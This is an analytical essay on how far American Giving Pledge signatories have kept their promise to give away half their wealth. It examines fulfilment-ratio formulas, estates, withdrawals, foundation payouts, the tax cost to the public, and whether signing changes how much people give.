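How much someone must give to reach half depends on how fast their fortune grows. Suppose a fortune grows at a rate r before gifts, and its owner gives away a share g of it each year. The fortune then grows at r − g. Adding up the gifts over T years and dividing by what is left at the end gives:

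G / W = g(1 − e^(−(r − g)T)) / (r − g)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The formula treats growth and giving as continuous. The donor reaches half when G / W equals 1, meaning they have given as much as they have left. The table shows the yearly giving this requires.

| Growth before gifts | Yearly giving to reach half in 15 years | Yearly giving to reach half in 30 years |
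|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| 8% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 11.7% | 10.3% |

If a fortune grows 12% a year, the donor has to give away about 8.5% of it every year for 15 years to reach a ratio of 50%. Giving 4% a year, the rate Buffett promised in 2010, would produce a ratio of 26%, close to the 25% implied by IPS's figures for him.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how fast the 32 have been giving. Their wealth grew by about 9.4% a year after gifts. IPS gives almost 19% because it divided the total growth of 283% by 15, which ignores compounding. Gifts of $176 billion mean they gave about 2.3% of their wealth a year, while their fortunes grew by about 11.3% a year before gifts. To have given away half by 2025, they would have had to give about 8.3% a year, three and a half times as much. Their real rate since signing was below 2.3%, because the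 $176 billion includes gifts from before 2010.

If they continued at these rates indefinitely, their ratio would level off at about 21%. To reach half, they would have to give much faster, make very large single gifts or leave large bequests.

The formula assumes steady growth and steady giving, which doesn't describe many billionaires. Some sell a company and give away the proceeds at once. George Lucas, who created *Star Wars*, sold Lucasfilm to Disney for $4.05 billion in 2012 and pledged the proceeds to his education foundation. By 2025, he and his wife, the businesswoman Mellody Hobson, were only about $500 million short of fulfilling the pledge.

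### Zuckerberg and Chan compared with Gates

Zuckerberg and Chan had $4 billion in 2010 and $173 billion in March 2025, when IPS began its analysis. By July they had $243 billion, and that $70 billion increase was about seven times what they had given away in fifteen years. Based on the July figure, their ratio was 3.9%, and they would have needed to give another $117 billion to reach half.

Their gifts equaled about 1.1% of their wealth a year, while their fortune grew by about 28% a year before gifts. To reach half by 2025 through steady giving, they would have had to give about 15% a year. That would have meant giving about $29 billion in total and having $29 billion left. Waiting has quadrupled the dollar cost of keeping the promise, but if they gave the full $117 billion now, they would still have $126 billion. Donors who pledge half of a growing fortune face no penalty for delay, since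 they always keep the other half.

The couple have also promised much more than the Giving Pledge requires. In 2015 they said they would give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes, and a spokesperson for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) repeated the promise to The Daily Beast. CZI, the LLC through which they do most of their giving, reports $7.22 billion in grants.

CZI's holdings are not public. A 2020 estimate put them at about $80 billion, and IPS suggested they could have grown to more than $300 billion by 2025. The later figure is hard to believe because it exceeds the couple's entire estimated fortune. Even if CZI holds most of their shares, the couple still own them through the LLC and have not irrevocably given them away.

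Gates's plan is easier for outsiders to check. In May 2025 he said he would give 99% of his remaining fortune to the Gates Foundation over the next 20 years, and that the foundation would then close. He had already given far more than Zuckerberg and Chan. IPS estimated that he and French Gates had put $23 billion into the foundation in the previous five years alone. Even so, his wealth had risen from $53 billion when the pledge began to $97 billion in 2019, according to the Chronicle.

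IPS valued the promised gift at $107 billion. Adding that to the $58 billion that Gates and French Gates had already given would raise their joint ratio from 30% to 85%, even if French Gates gave nothing more. The plan covers only his fortune, and she now does much of her giving through her own LLC, Pivotal Ventures.

It is less clear whether the foundation can spend everything by 2045. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects it to pay out $9 billion to $10 billion a year. IPS cited researchers who doubted that this would be enough, because both Gates's fortune and the foundation's assets will probably grow. A rough calculation supports their doubts. If the promised $107 billion and the foundation's existing $75 billion earned 5% a year, and the foundation spent $10 billion a year, it would still have about $150 billion after 20 years. It would have to spend about $14.6 billion a year to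 reach zero. Spending $10 billion a year would be enough only if the money earned less than 1% a year.

Gates can revoke his plan until he transfers the money, just as Zuckerberg and Chan can revoke theirs. But he has named a recipient and a date, so people can check over the next two decades whether he is falling behind. Zuckerberg and Chan are in their early forties and have promised to give within their lifetimes, so their deadline may be another fifty years away.

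### Why no living signatory has broken the pledge

The Giving Pledge sets no schedule and lets people give by will, so no living signatory has broken it, even though IPS says that the vast majority are "not on track". Even Ellison, with a ratio of 0.6%, has not broken it. The Cases told the Chronicle in 2019 that their estate plans would meet their commitment.

This reply is correct about what signatories promised, and IPS would have been more accurate to call the pledge "not yet fulfilled" for those still living. Their wills could still cover the missing $367 billion, which is about 40% of what the 32 have left. On average, they could reach half by leaving that share to charity and the rest to their families.

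But the same argument would excuse any amount of giving, however small, for as long as the signatory lives. That could be decades, since signatories range in age from their thirties to over 100, according to The Giving Pledge (2026). IPS found that only a handful of living 2010 signatories had given away half their wealth or publicly announced wills that would give away that much.

Buffett was one of the few who did announce his plans, and his case shows how much a ratio measured during life can leave out. *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026) reports that he had given at least $66 billion by the time he died and left about $157.5 billion. His ratio at death was about 30%, well short of half, but carrying out his published plan for the remaining shares would bring it close to 100%. Three days after his death, *Q&A* (2026), published on IPS's website Inequality.org,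 credited him with putting the vast majority of his fortune into philanthropy.

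## Pledges after death, withdrawal or amendment

The Giving Pledge sets no deadline except death, so signatories who have died are the best test of whether people keep it. By July 2025, 22 American signatories had died without leaving a spouse who had also signed. The Institute for Policy Studies found that eight had given away at least half their wealth, counting lifetime gifts and bequests. Fortune (2025) wrote that these eight had met their pledge "before death", but at least one reached the halfway mark only through his will. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the eight include Chuck Feeney, a co-founder of Duty Free Shoppers, the hotel heir Barron Hilton, the oilman T. Boone Pickens, and the couple Jim and Virginia Stowers.

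On average, the 22 signatories who died gave away 43% of their wealth, compared with 17.8% for the original signatories who are alive and still billionaires. Wills account for some of the difference, which partly supports signatories who say their estates will cover what they haven't yet given, though most of those who died still fell short of their pledges. They also had much smaller fortunes, averaging about $2 billion each, compared with $28 billion for the living group.

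### How reliable the count is

IPS counts 8 deceased signatories who kept the pledge and says "the remaining 13" gave less than half, which leaves one of the 22 unaccounted for. The 13 may be a slip for 14, or IPS may have had too little information about one estate. The share who kept the pledge is 36% if the missing signatory fell short and 41% if not. Some of the 13 could still reach half, because their estates are unsettled.

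IPS's dollar totals also conflict. It says that the 22 had $43.4 billion when they died, but that the 14 of them who signed in 2010 had $59 billion, which is more than the whole group. The lower figure is probably right. IPS repeats it in its detailed discussion, and it fits the profiles of seven dead signatories, who had about $33 billion between them. That leaves about $10 billion for the other 15, at least five of whom had given away most of their money. The $59 billion may include lifetime gifts as well as wealth at death. Neither total affects the count of eight.

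A bigger problem is that the formula, as IPS describes it, counts bequests twice in the denominator. It divides a dead signatory's giving, including bequests, by the sum of that giving and their wealth at death, which already includes the bequeathed money. Someone who gave nothing while alive and left an entire $10 billion fortune to charity would score 10 / (10 + 10), or 50%. Someone who left $8 billion of the same fortune to charity would score 44% and fail, although the Giving Pledge explicitly allows people to give by will.

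If L is lifetime gifts, B is bequests to charity and W is wealth at death, the fulfillment ratio should be:

(L + B) / (L + W)

IPS doesn't seem to have applied its formula consistently. Hilton had $4.5 billion when he died in 2019 and gave $3.6 billion in total, $2.4 billion of it by will. The stated formula would give him 44%, but IPS reports 77% and counts him as one of the eight. The corrected formula gives 63%, so he did keep the pledge. The banker David Rockefeller had $3.3 billion when he died and gave $1.7 billion in total, about $700 million of it by will. IPS's figure of roughly a third matches its stated formula, while the corrected formula gives 40%.

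Rockefeller falls short either way, and so do the other three people IPS profiles as having given less than half. But someone else IPS counted as falling short may have left most of a fortune to charity, so more than eight people may have kept the pledge.

### Feeney, Allen and Sanford

Feeney gave away his $8 billion fortune through his foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, which began spending down its assets in 2012, paid everything out to working charities and closed in 2020. He was living in a modest apartment in San Francisco when he died in 2023, and he left no large estate to dispute. IPS says the giving took 22 years, so much of it must have come before the Giving Pledge existed. Feeney also helped inspire the pledge. According to Gates, Feeney said people should be encouraged to give "as much as possible during their lifetime", rather than just 50%.

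Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Gates, left most of his giving to his estate. He signed in 2010, and when he died in 2018 he had given away about $2 billion and still had $20 billion. His estate then gave almost $1 billion to his foundation. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that IPS listed him at 18% and that much of the estate was in a trust controlled by his sister Jody.

Allen's estate made a $3.1 billion bequest in 2025, seven years after his death. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reported that American bequests rose 16.6% that year to $62 billion, so this gift accounted for about a third of the increase. It also doubled the amount Allen's fortune had given to charity. His lifetime gifts and wealth at death add up to $22 billion, so his ratio is now 28%, or about 32% if the 18% was correct. The estate would have to give another $4 billion to $5 billion to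 reach half, and more if the target is half of what the assets have grown to since 2018.

Denny Sanford, a South Dakota banker who made his money from high-interest credit cards, died on July 18, 2026, at 90. He told *Forbes* in 2007 that he wanted to die broke. Lake (2026) reports in *‘I want to die broke’* that he had given away more than $4 billion, about half of it to the hospital system named after him, and still had an estimated $2.4 billion in March. His ratio was therefore at least 62%, even if he left nothing more to charity.

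But Sanford, who signed in 2010, was no longer a signatory. The Giving Pledge had removed him in May 2023 after the release of documents from a child pornography investigation. A spokesperson told *Forbes* that the removal was in keeping with "the spirit and intention of the Giving Pledge community", The Daily Beast reported. South Dakota's attorney general had declined to file charges in 2022, finding no offenses that the state could prosecute. Sanford's lawyers said that other people had access to his devices and pointed to signs of hacking.

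IPS left Sanford out of its report because he had been removed from the list. He had probably given away more than half his wealth by 2025, while still a billionaire, so if IPS had included him, the Arnolds would not have been the only pledgers in its calculation to have done so. The removal does not seem to have stopped him from giving. He donated $321 million in 2025, which ranked him 14th among American donors.

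### What delays or shrinks a bequest

Rich people often own things that are hard to sell quickly. Allen owned two professional sports teams, the Seattle Seahawks and the Portland Trail Blazers. Sanford was still chairman and chief executive of his bank's holding company when he died, according to UC San Diego's *Remembering T. Denny Sanford*. An executor selling a private company must value it, find a buyer and settle any taxes, and may have good reasons to wait for a better price. The estate of George Mitchell, a Texas oilman who died in 2013, was still sending money to his family's foundation in 2023.

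Trusts can shrink a bequest much more than slow sales do. A will normally goes through probate, the court process for settling an estate, and becomes a public record. It doesn't control assets already in a trust, which go to the beneficiaries the trust names, usually in private. Rockefeller had planned to leave most of his wealth to charity, but trusts for his children held the majority of the $3.3 billion. Wealth estimates may include such assets even though the person could no longer give them away.

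Albert Ueltschi, who founded an aviation training company, signed the pledge in 2012 and died a month later. He had already moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs, which left an estate of $2.1 billion. He gave about $400 million to charity during his life and in his will, which is at most 19% by the corrected formula. Counting the assets in the trusts would roughly halve that percentage. Nonprofit Quarterly said he had technically complied with the pledge, but IPS's figures don't support this.

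Ueltschi's will would also have left charities nothing if there had been no federal estate tax when he died. The tax had lapsed in 2010, but Congress had brought it back by the time he died in 2012, so the charities received their money. Because bequests to charity are exempt from the tax and the top rate in 2012 was 35%, leaving a dollar to charity cost his heirs as little as 65 cents, instead of the full dollar it would have cost without the tax.

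The table shows what is known about eight estates. The ratios use the corrected formula, and those for Allen and Sanford may still rise.

| Signatory or former signatory | Died | Wealth at death ($ billion) | Known giving, including bequests ($ billion) | Fulfillment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Feeney | 2023 | Very little | 8 | About 100% |
| T. Boone Pickens | 2019 | 0.5 | 1 | At least 67% |
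| Barron Hilton | 2019 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 63% |
| Denny Sanford | 2026 | 2.4 (March estimate) | More than 4 | At least 62% |
| David Rockefeller | 2017 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 40% |
| Paul Allen | 2018 | 20 | 6.1 | 28% |
| George Mitchell | 2013 | 3 | 0.6 | 19% |
| Albert Ueltschi | 2012 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 16–19% |

People can also change their plans until they die. When Buffett stopped giving to the Gates Foundation, he broke a separate promise to support it for life, according to *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026). *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation, Warren Buffett is quietly* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he had given it $48 billion by then. He didn't break the Giving Pledge, because gifts to his family's foundations also count.

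Buffett's remaining shares will be by far the largest test of the pledge. They were worth more than $140 billion in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warren Buffett stops donating to Gates Foundation over Epstein revelations* (2026). That is more than three times what the 22 had between them. The shares should be easier to distribute than Allen's estate because they are all in one publicly traded company and Buffett named the recipients and set a deadline.

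### Leaving while alive

Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed the Giving Pledge in 2019. In mid-2024 his letter disappeared from the pledge's website. The organization said he had left voluntarily, and Armstrong has never explained why. *The Billionaire Backlash Against a Philanthropic Dream*, a New York Times article (Schleifer, 2026), called his departure unprecedented and described the few people who had left before him as "criminals and con men".

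Armstrong doesn't seem to have suffered for leaving, and he still runs Coinbase. He got some unwelcome press two years later, but also some approval. The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the departures in *Good Riddance to the ‘Giving Pledge’* (2026), arguing that the pledge had always been more about image than substance.

Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison stayed in the Giving Pledge but wrote on X in 2025 that he was "amending" his pledge. He said he still believed in the pledge's idea but also wanted to put money into for-profit work, including a research program at the University of Oxford. Shibu (2026), in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*, described the program as Ellison's own institute.

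It is unclear what Ellison now promises, because he did not say how much would go to business and how much to charity. For-profit research may do a lot of good, but investing in it does not count as giving. If he still gives away half of his fortune, the amendment changes nothing, since the pledge lets him invest the other half however he likes. If he means the investments to replace some of that giving, he has lowered his promise by an unknown amount. By IPS's count, he had given away less than 1% of his fortune, so whether he keeps the pledge depends almost entirely on what he gives from now on.

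Ellison doesn't seem to have faced any consequences for amending his pledge either. The Giving Pledge kept him on its list, and his original letter was still on its website in March 2026.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lost his fortune before he left the Giving Pledge. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and police in the Bahamas arrested him the next month on US fraud charges. IPS says the Giving Pledge removed him from its website, while Schleifer reports that he withdrew before it could. His losses came from the collapse and the criminal case, and leaving the pledge added little to them. However sincere the donor, a promise to give away half of a fortune is worth nothing to charities if the fortune disappears. Charities would at least have received money he gave earlier, although creditors of a fraudulent business can sometimes recover such gifts.

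Sanford's removal was the only one of these exits that the organization imposed as a penalty. He lost his place on the list and faced another round of news stories about the investigation. The Giving Pledge is not known to have removed anyone for giving too little.

### Peter Thiel's campaign

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, never signed the Giving Pledge. He told the *Times* that he had strongly discouraged people from signing and had "gently encouraged" about a dozen signatories to withdraw. He said that most of those he spoke to at least expressed regret.

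Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk that his money would go to left-wing charities chosen by Gates (Coacci, 2025, *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating*). Thiel multiplied the amount at stake by the chance that Musk would die within a year, and told him that staying in the pledge was like giving Gates $1.4 billion. By Thiel's account, Musk answered, "What am I supposed to do—give it to my children?" Thiel's calculation is mistaken because signatories choose their own recipients, so Musk doesn't have to give any money to Gates or to charities Gates chooses.

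There is no public evidence that Thiel has persuaded anyone to leave. Armstrong is the only signatory known to have withdrawn without a scandal, and Thiel had nothing to do with that decision, though he congratulated Armstrong afterwards. Schleifer doesn't connect Thiel to Ellison's amendment either. Angelo (2026), *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, ran in *Fortune* under a headline that ended "and it's working", but it names nobody who left because of Thiel. Another version of the article had a more cautious headline, with "it may be working" instead.

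Thiel may have had more success than the public list shows. He said that quitting openly "feels very, very dangerous", that people feel "blackmailed" into staying, and that there are quieter ways to undo a pledge. He is not a neutral witness, but he is right that signatories can abandon the pledge without telling anyone. They can stop giving and rewrite their wills, and their letters will stay on the website. If the fear of bad publicity works as he describes, it keeps people on the list but doesn't necessarily make them give. The number of withdrawals is therefore a poor measure of how many signatories have changed their minds.

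### Fewer new signatures

The decline in new signatures is easier to see. Schleifer counted 113 in the pledge's first five years, 72 in the next five and 43 in the five after that, including only 4 in 2024. In 2025 the number recovered to 14, among them Craig Newmark of Craigslist and Drew Houston of Dropbox. (The three periods add up to only 228, fewer than the 256 that IPS counted, so the two must have counted differently.)

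The pool of possible signatories has grown. The United States had 403 billionaires when the pledge began and 876 in 2025. People with less than $1 billion can also join if they are able and plan to give away at least $500 million.

Thiel can't be the main cause, because much of the decline came before the backlash that Schleifer dates to the past two years. Some decline was probably inevitable, since many early signatories were friends of the founders and the people most willing to sign had already done so. Tom Tierney, who advises wealthy donors and sits on the Gates Foundation's board, said large gifts now attract more criticism than praise. John Arnold thought the pledge had been caught up in a wider backlash against charitable giving. Gates's ties to Jeffrey Epstein have not helped either. None of these explanations has been tested, and a decline in signatures doesn't show that existing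 signatories are giving less.

In an email that the *Times* published in March 2026, Buffett wrote that he firmly believed in the pledge, considered it "quite a success", and still contacted possible members on a small scale. Angelo suggested that Buffett had cast doubt on whether the pledge was feasible by telling shareholders that some of his early philanthropic plans had not worked out. But Buffett told the *Times* that he meant older ideas, such as reducing the threat of nuclear war.

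Melinda French Gates was less satisfied, saying she wished the pledge had been more successful and that some signatories "aren't ready" to give. In 2010, Buffett had spoken of "trillions over time". Half the combined wealth of the American signatories who were still billionaires in 2025 is about $850 billion, so reaching even $1 trillion would take further growth in their fortunes, gifts of well over half, or many more signatories.

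## Where the donated money went

Most of the money signatories have given away went first to foundations that they or their relatives control. By 2025 the 2010 group had given $206 billion to charity, according to the Institute for Policy Studies (IPS), and $164 billion of it, or 80%, went to private foundations. At least $5 billion more went to donor-advised funds (DAFs). That leaves about $37 billion, or 18%, that may have gone directly to working charities.

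More recent gifts followed the same path, though less often. Thirteen signatories were among the 50 largest American donors of 2024, and they gave or pledged $9.3 billion that year. Almost $5.1 billion of this went mainly to foundations and DAFs. (IPS calls that 57%, but it works out to 55%.)

At least 24 of the 57 signatories from 2010 give most of their money to organizations they founded, nearly all of them medical or educational. Carl Icahn, for example, supports seven Icahn Charter Schools. These organizations are working charities, so they do spend the money, but the founder usually has a large say in how.

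### How long foundations hold the money

A gift to a foundation helps working charities only as the foundation pays it out. IPS found 44 foundations set up by living 2010 signatories. These foundations held $120 billion in 2023 and had a median payout rate of 9.2%. The median for American foundations was much lower, at 5.71% in 2022, according to the IRS. Foundations set up by signatories who have died held $12.9 billion and had a median payout rate of 6.5%.

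A foundation whose investments earn 7% a year grows by 2% a year if it pays out 5% of its assets annually, and shrinks by 2.2% a year if it pays out 9.2%.

| | 5% payout | 9.2% payout |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out after 10 years | $55 million | $83 million |
| Still in the foundation after 10 years | $122 million | $80 million |
| Paid out after 20 years | $121 million | $150 million |
| Still in the foundation after 20 years | $149 million | $64 million |
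| Year in which total payments reach $100 million | 17th | 13th |

These figures understate the wait, because $1 million in 17 years is worth less than $1 million today. If we discount later payments by the 7% a year that the money could have earned, a foundation that pays out 5% a year takes more than 14 years to pass on half the value of the gift and 48 years to pass on 90%. A foundation that pays out 9.2% a year takes about 8 years to pass on half and 26 years to pass on 90%.

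The 9.2% median may understate how quickly foundations spend their money overall, because a median gives a small family foundation as much weight as the Gates Foundation. The Gates Foundation plans to spend $9 billion to $10 billion a year, which is 12% to 13% of what it held in 2025.

On the other hand, some of what a foundation pays out never reaches a working charity. A foundation can count reasonable administrative costs toward the 5% minimum. The Conrad N. Hilton Foundation, which received most of Barron Hilton's bequest, had $7.1 billion in assets in 2023. It granted $280 million, or 3.9% of its assets, and spent $67 million on overhead. In a more extreme example, Steve and Jean Case's foundation granted less than $1 million over five years, while paying about $1.6 million to its trustees and five highest-paid employees. It counted all of that pay toward its charitable distributions.

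Grants to DAFs also count toward the 5% minimum. The foundation of Paul Singer, a hedge fund manager who signed the Giving Pledge in 2013, sent 73% of its grants to DAFs between 2014 and 2023. Since DAFs have no required payout, a foundation can meet the minimum for years while most of its money stays under the donor's influence.

### The Musk Foundation

Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012 and had given about $8.4 billion by 2025, according to IPS. Most of it was Tesla stock, including $5.7 billion in shares that he gave his foundation in 2021. The Musk Foundation had $14.7 billion at the end of 2024, which made it the fifth-largest private foundation in the United States, according to *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (Internazionale, 2026), a translation of an article in *The Economist*. Its latest tax filing showed about $16 billion a year later (Tronco, 2026, *Elon Musk spends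 about an hour a week*), which is almost twice as much as Musk is known to have given to charity.

The table combines that report with the Musk Foundation's earlier tax returns (*Form 990-PF*) for 2023 and 2024.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required minimum for the year | 424 | 446 | Not reported |
| Paid out | 237 | 474 | Nearly 400 |
| Part of the year's minimum left for the next year | 422 | 394 | Not reported |
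| Grants to The Foundation, another Musk nonprofit | 137 | 370 | More than 310 |
| Grants to DAFs | 25 | 35 | 20 |

A foundation has until the end of the following year to distribute each year's minimum before the penalty taxes start. The Musk Foundation has used this extra year repeatedly. It still owed $234 million for 2022 when 2023 began, so all but $2 million of what it paid out in 2023 counted toward the previous year. In 2024 it paid out a record amount, but $422 million of that made up the shortfall from 2023.

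It therefore ended 2022, 2023 and 2024 short of each year's 5% target, but the two returns show that it made up the first two shortfalls on time. The $394 million left from 2024 was due by the end of 2025. The foundation gave away nearly $400 million that year, which would have covered that amount and left almost nothing to count toward the 2025 minimum. If its investments averaged $12 billion over the year, that minimum would be about $590 million, and the foundation would have to pay nearly all of it by the end of 2026.

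This is legal, and a delay of one year matters much less than where the grants went. Over the three years, the foundation paid out about $1.1 billion. Almost three-quarters of it went to The Foundation, a nonprofit that Musk set up to run a school in Bastrop, Texas, and eventually a university. The two organizations use the same post office box. Another $80 million went to DAFs at Fidelity Charitable. That leaves about $210 million for all other recipients, including $54 million in 2023 for the X Prize Foundation's work on removing carbon from the atmosphere.

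The Foundation is legally a school, so it has no required payout, and it may not have spent much of the money yet. Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026) reported that the school received $407 million of Tesla shares in the year to June 2025, sold none of them and spent less than $800,000. Novaknown is a little-known site, but it links to the school's tax return as its source. A new university needs buildings and an endowment, so holding the shares for a few years could be sensible. But if the figures are right, most of the Musk Foundation's grants have so far moved money from one Musk nonprofit to another.

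These donations fulfill little of Musk's pledge because his fortune is so large. *Forbes* put it at about $812 billion in November 2026, Tronco reported. If his giving is still close to $8.4 billion, his fulfillment ratio is about 1%.

### MacKenzie Scott's direct gifts

MacKenzie Scott gives very large sums to working charities and usually lets them decide how to spend the money. *After $26 billion in gifts, MacKenzie Scott is still worth $27 billion* (Lin, 2026) reported in late November that she had just given $8 million to Achieve Atlanta, which helps students in that city. Based on the headline's two totals, her fulfillment ratio is 49%, and she could raise it to 50% by giving another $500 million. The ratio was about 42% in June, so her wealth may have fallen since then, or the two estimates of her wealth may have used different methods.

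MacKenzie Scott lets recipients decide how to spend her gifts. In California, she gave $461 million to 16 public education institutions on those terms, according to *MacKenzie Scott gave California public education $461 million* (Lake, 2026). Other big donors often want more control, or at least more recognition. *MacKenzie Scott’s gifts come with no strings* (Lake, 2026) compares her giving with the four largest gifts to democracy programs between 2021 and 2025, which totaled $189 million and all created or expanded university institutes named after the donors.

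Scott also uses intermediaries. She manages her giving through an LLC called Yield Giving, and IPS suspects she uses DAFs more than the earlier signatories did. But she has given large amounts to working charities every year since 2020. Some other signatories also give mostly without a foundation. David Rubenstein, a co-founder of the private equity firm Carlyle, has given about $1 billion directly to charities and publishes a list of his gifts. Marc Benioff, who founded the software company Salesforce, and his wife Lynne have given about $1.1 billion directly, far more than through their foundation.

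The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group that surveys charities about their donors, produced the main evaluation of Scott's gifts. Its study, which IPS cites, called their effect "transformative". Most recipients reported that the money had strengthened their finances and their work. This is useful evidence that charities can handle sudden large gifts, but weaker evidence of how much good the money did, because it relies heavily on the recipients' own accounts, and a charity that has just received an unusually large gift has good reason to be positive.

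Musk has accused Scott of making the world worse, according to Internazionale. He has also argued that giving money away well is very hard. That is a reasonable argument for hiring people who are good at it, but the Musk Foundation has no employees. Musk and one other director each reported working there about an hour a week, and the third reported six minutes a week.

### The case for foundations

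A foundation with a professional staff can learn which programs work and support them for decades. Long-term support matters for vaccines because manufacturers and health ministries need to know years in advance that someone will pay. In June 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $1.6 billion to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. A donor who gave everything away in one year could not easily make such a commitment, or redirect money as the evidence changed.

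Ted Turner's experience also supports keeping a foundation open. He gave $1 billion in 1998 to create the United Nations Foundation and planned to close it after ten years. The UN asked him to keep it going because of its work on childhood diseases and humanitarian relief, and he agreed.

Giving shares to a foundation early also means that charity benefits if their price rises. John and Ann Doerr's foundation has made grants worth about 17 times what they gave it, and it still had $227 million left. If the couple had kept the shares and only promised to give later, that growth would have belonged to them, and they could have changed their minds. A working charity could also have held the shares, but most need money to spend now and would probably have sold them.

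Some of these foundations also pay out far more than the law requires. The Doerrs' foundation paid out more than 65% of its assets in 2023. A foundation can also close after making all its grants, as Chuck Feeney's Atlantic Philanthropies did.

The case is therefore strong for foundations that have expert staff and spend steadily, but it doesn't extend to those that mostly hold money or pass it to a DAF. The 9.2% median suggests that signatories' foundations spend faster than average, although IPS did not measure how much of that spending reached working charities.

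### What the gifts cost the public

Donors pay less tax when they give to charity, so the public bears part of the cost. IPS puts the public's share at up to 74 cents per dollar donated. It says the figure combines savings on income, capital gains and estate taxes, but it doesn't show the calculation. The top federal rates for the three taxes in 2025 (37%, 20% and 40%) produce the same number if the estate tax is applied to what is left after the other two.

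Suppose a billionaire owns a share worth $1 that cost almost nothing. The table compares giving the share to charity with selling it and leaving the proceeds to the family.

| Cents | Sell and keep the money | Give the share away |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax | −20 | 0 |
| Value of the share after that tax | 80 | 0 |
| Income tax saved | 0 | 37 |
| Estate tax at 40% | −32 | −14.8 |
| Left for the heirs | 48 | 22.2 |

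The gift costs the heirs 25.8 cents, although the charity receives a full dollar. The government loses the other 74.2 cents.

Few signatories would save this much on most of their giving. The law limits how much of a year's income a donor can offset with charitable deductions, which matters a great deal to someone whose gifts are many times their income. Billionaires can also avoid capital gains tax by holding their shares until they die, because heirs don't owe the tax on earlier growth. If a signatory would have done this anyway, leaving the shares to charity rather than to heirs saves only the estate tax, or 40 cents per dollar.

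The living 2010 billionaires still needed to give $367 billion. At 74 cents per dollar, the Treasury would lose the $272 billion that IPS warned about. If they gave it all by will, the Treasury would lose about $147 billion, or less if they would otherwise have used trusts to avoid estate tax.

IPS estimated that Musk's $5.7 billion gift in 2021 saved him $2.81 billion in income tax and $1.77 billion in capital gains tax, a total of about $4.6 billion, or 80% of the gift. This is higher than 74% because IPS assumed that he faced the top state tax rates as well as the federal ones. It also assumed that he would otherwise have sold the shares. If he had kept them, he would not have owed the capital gains tax that year.

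A donor can claim the income tax deduction as soon as a foundation receives the gift, so the public loses tax revenue early, even if the foundation takes decades to pass the money on. The foundation then pays a tax of only 1.39% on its investment income. The Musk Foundation owed $286,195 of this tax for 2024, because most of its wealth was in unsold shares that had risen in value.

### Cash and ownership stakes

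Proposals to share the profits of AI often involve giving people cash or company shares. Very little of the money from the Giving Pledge seems to have reached people in either form. IPS doesn't give a figure, and the examples in its work and in the tax returns are small.

The Musk Foundation gave $2.2 million in 2023 and $1.4 million in 2024 to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. That was about 0.5% of what it paid out in those years. The financier Michael Milken's foundations fund $25,000 awards for up to 40 teachers per round, or at most $1 million. Robert F. Smith, a private equity investor who signed in 2017, pledged $34 million to pay off the student loans of Morehouse College's class of 2019. This was close to a cash gift, since it reduced the graduates' debt without conditions. Other signatories may have given more to charities like GiveDirectly without IPS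 recording it separately.

None of the gifts that IPS profiled gave members of the public shares in a company. David and Barbara Green came closest when they gave away ownership of Hobby Lobby, but it went to a charity rather than to workers or customers. Signatories have mostly paid for services such as schools, hospitals, research and vaccines. Their record is therefore good evidence about whether very rich people give to charity as promised, but it is almost no help in predicting whether they would keep a promise to hand out cash or shares.

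## Whether pledging changes giving

Signatories' gifts show how far they have fulfilled their pledges, but not how much they gave because they signed. Someone who has given away 5% of a fortune might have given only 2% without the pledge, and someone who has given away 70% might have planned to do so anyway. Researchers can't observe what signatories would have given without signing, so they have to estimate it from similar people who never signed.

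By the Institute for Policy Studies' count, only 110 of the 876 billionaires in the United States in 2025 had signed the Giving Pledge.

A good study would follow both groups from before the signing to after it. Suppose signatories gave 1.5% of their wealth a year before they signed and 2.5% afterwards, while similar people who didn't sign went from 1% to 1.6% over the same years. Signatories' giving rose by 1 percentage point, but giving by the others rose by 0.6 points without any pledge. The estimated effect of signing is the remaining 0.4 points:

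(2.5 − 1.5) − (1.6 − 1.0) = 0.4

This estimate is right only if giving by the two groups would have risen equally without the pledge. That is doubtful, because people may sign when they are about to give more anyway, for example after selling a company. Some signatories also have no useful baseline, such as MacKenzie Scott, who signed two months after the divorce that gave her a fortune of her own.

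### George Soros and the selection problem

George Soros attended the 2009 dinner in New York that led to the Giving Pledge, but he never signed. Lake reported in July 2026 that *Forbes* estimates Soros has given away 76% of his fortune, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett. Both figures count only money that has reached working charities.

Comparing signatories with other billionaires raises a selection problem, because people who already intend to give a lot are more likely to sign. Signatories would probably give more even if signing had no effect. If Soros had signed in 2010 and changed nothing else, the pledge's supporters could now cite him as one of the best examples of it working. But the pledge would have had nothing to do with his giving, which has been on a large scale since 1984.

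Many early signatories resembled Soros in this way. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed Michael Bloomberg, Ted Turner, David Rockefeller, and Eli and Edythe Broad among those who had given away vast sums before they signed. Soon after eBay went public in 1998, its founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam had said they would give away most of their wealth. Chuck Feeney at first refused to sign, explaining, "I cannot pledge that which I already had given."

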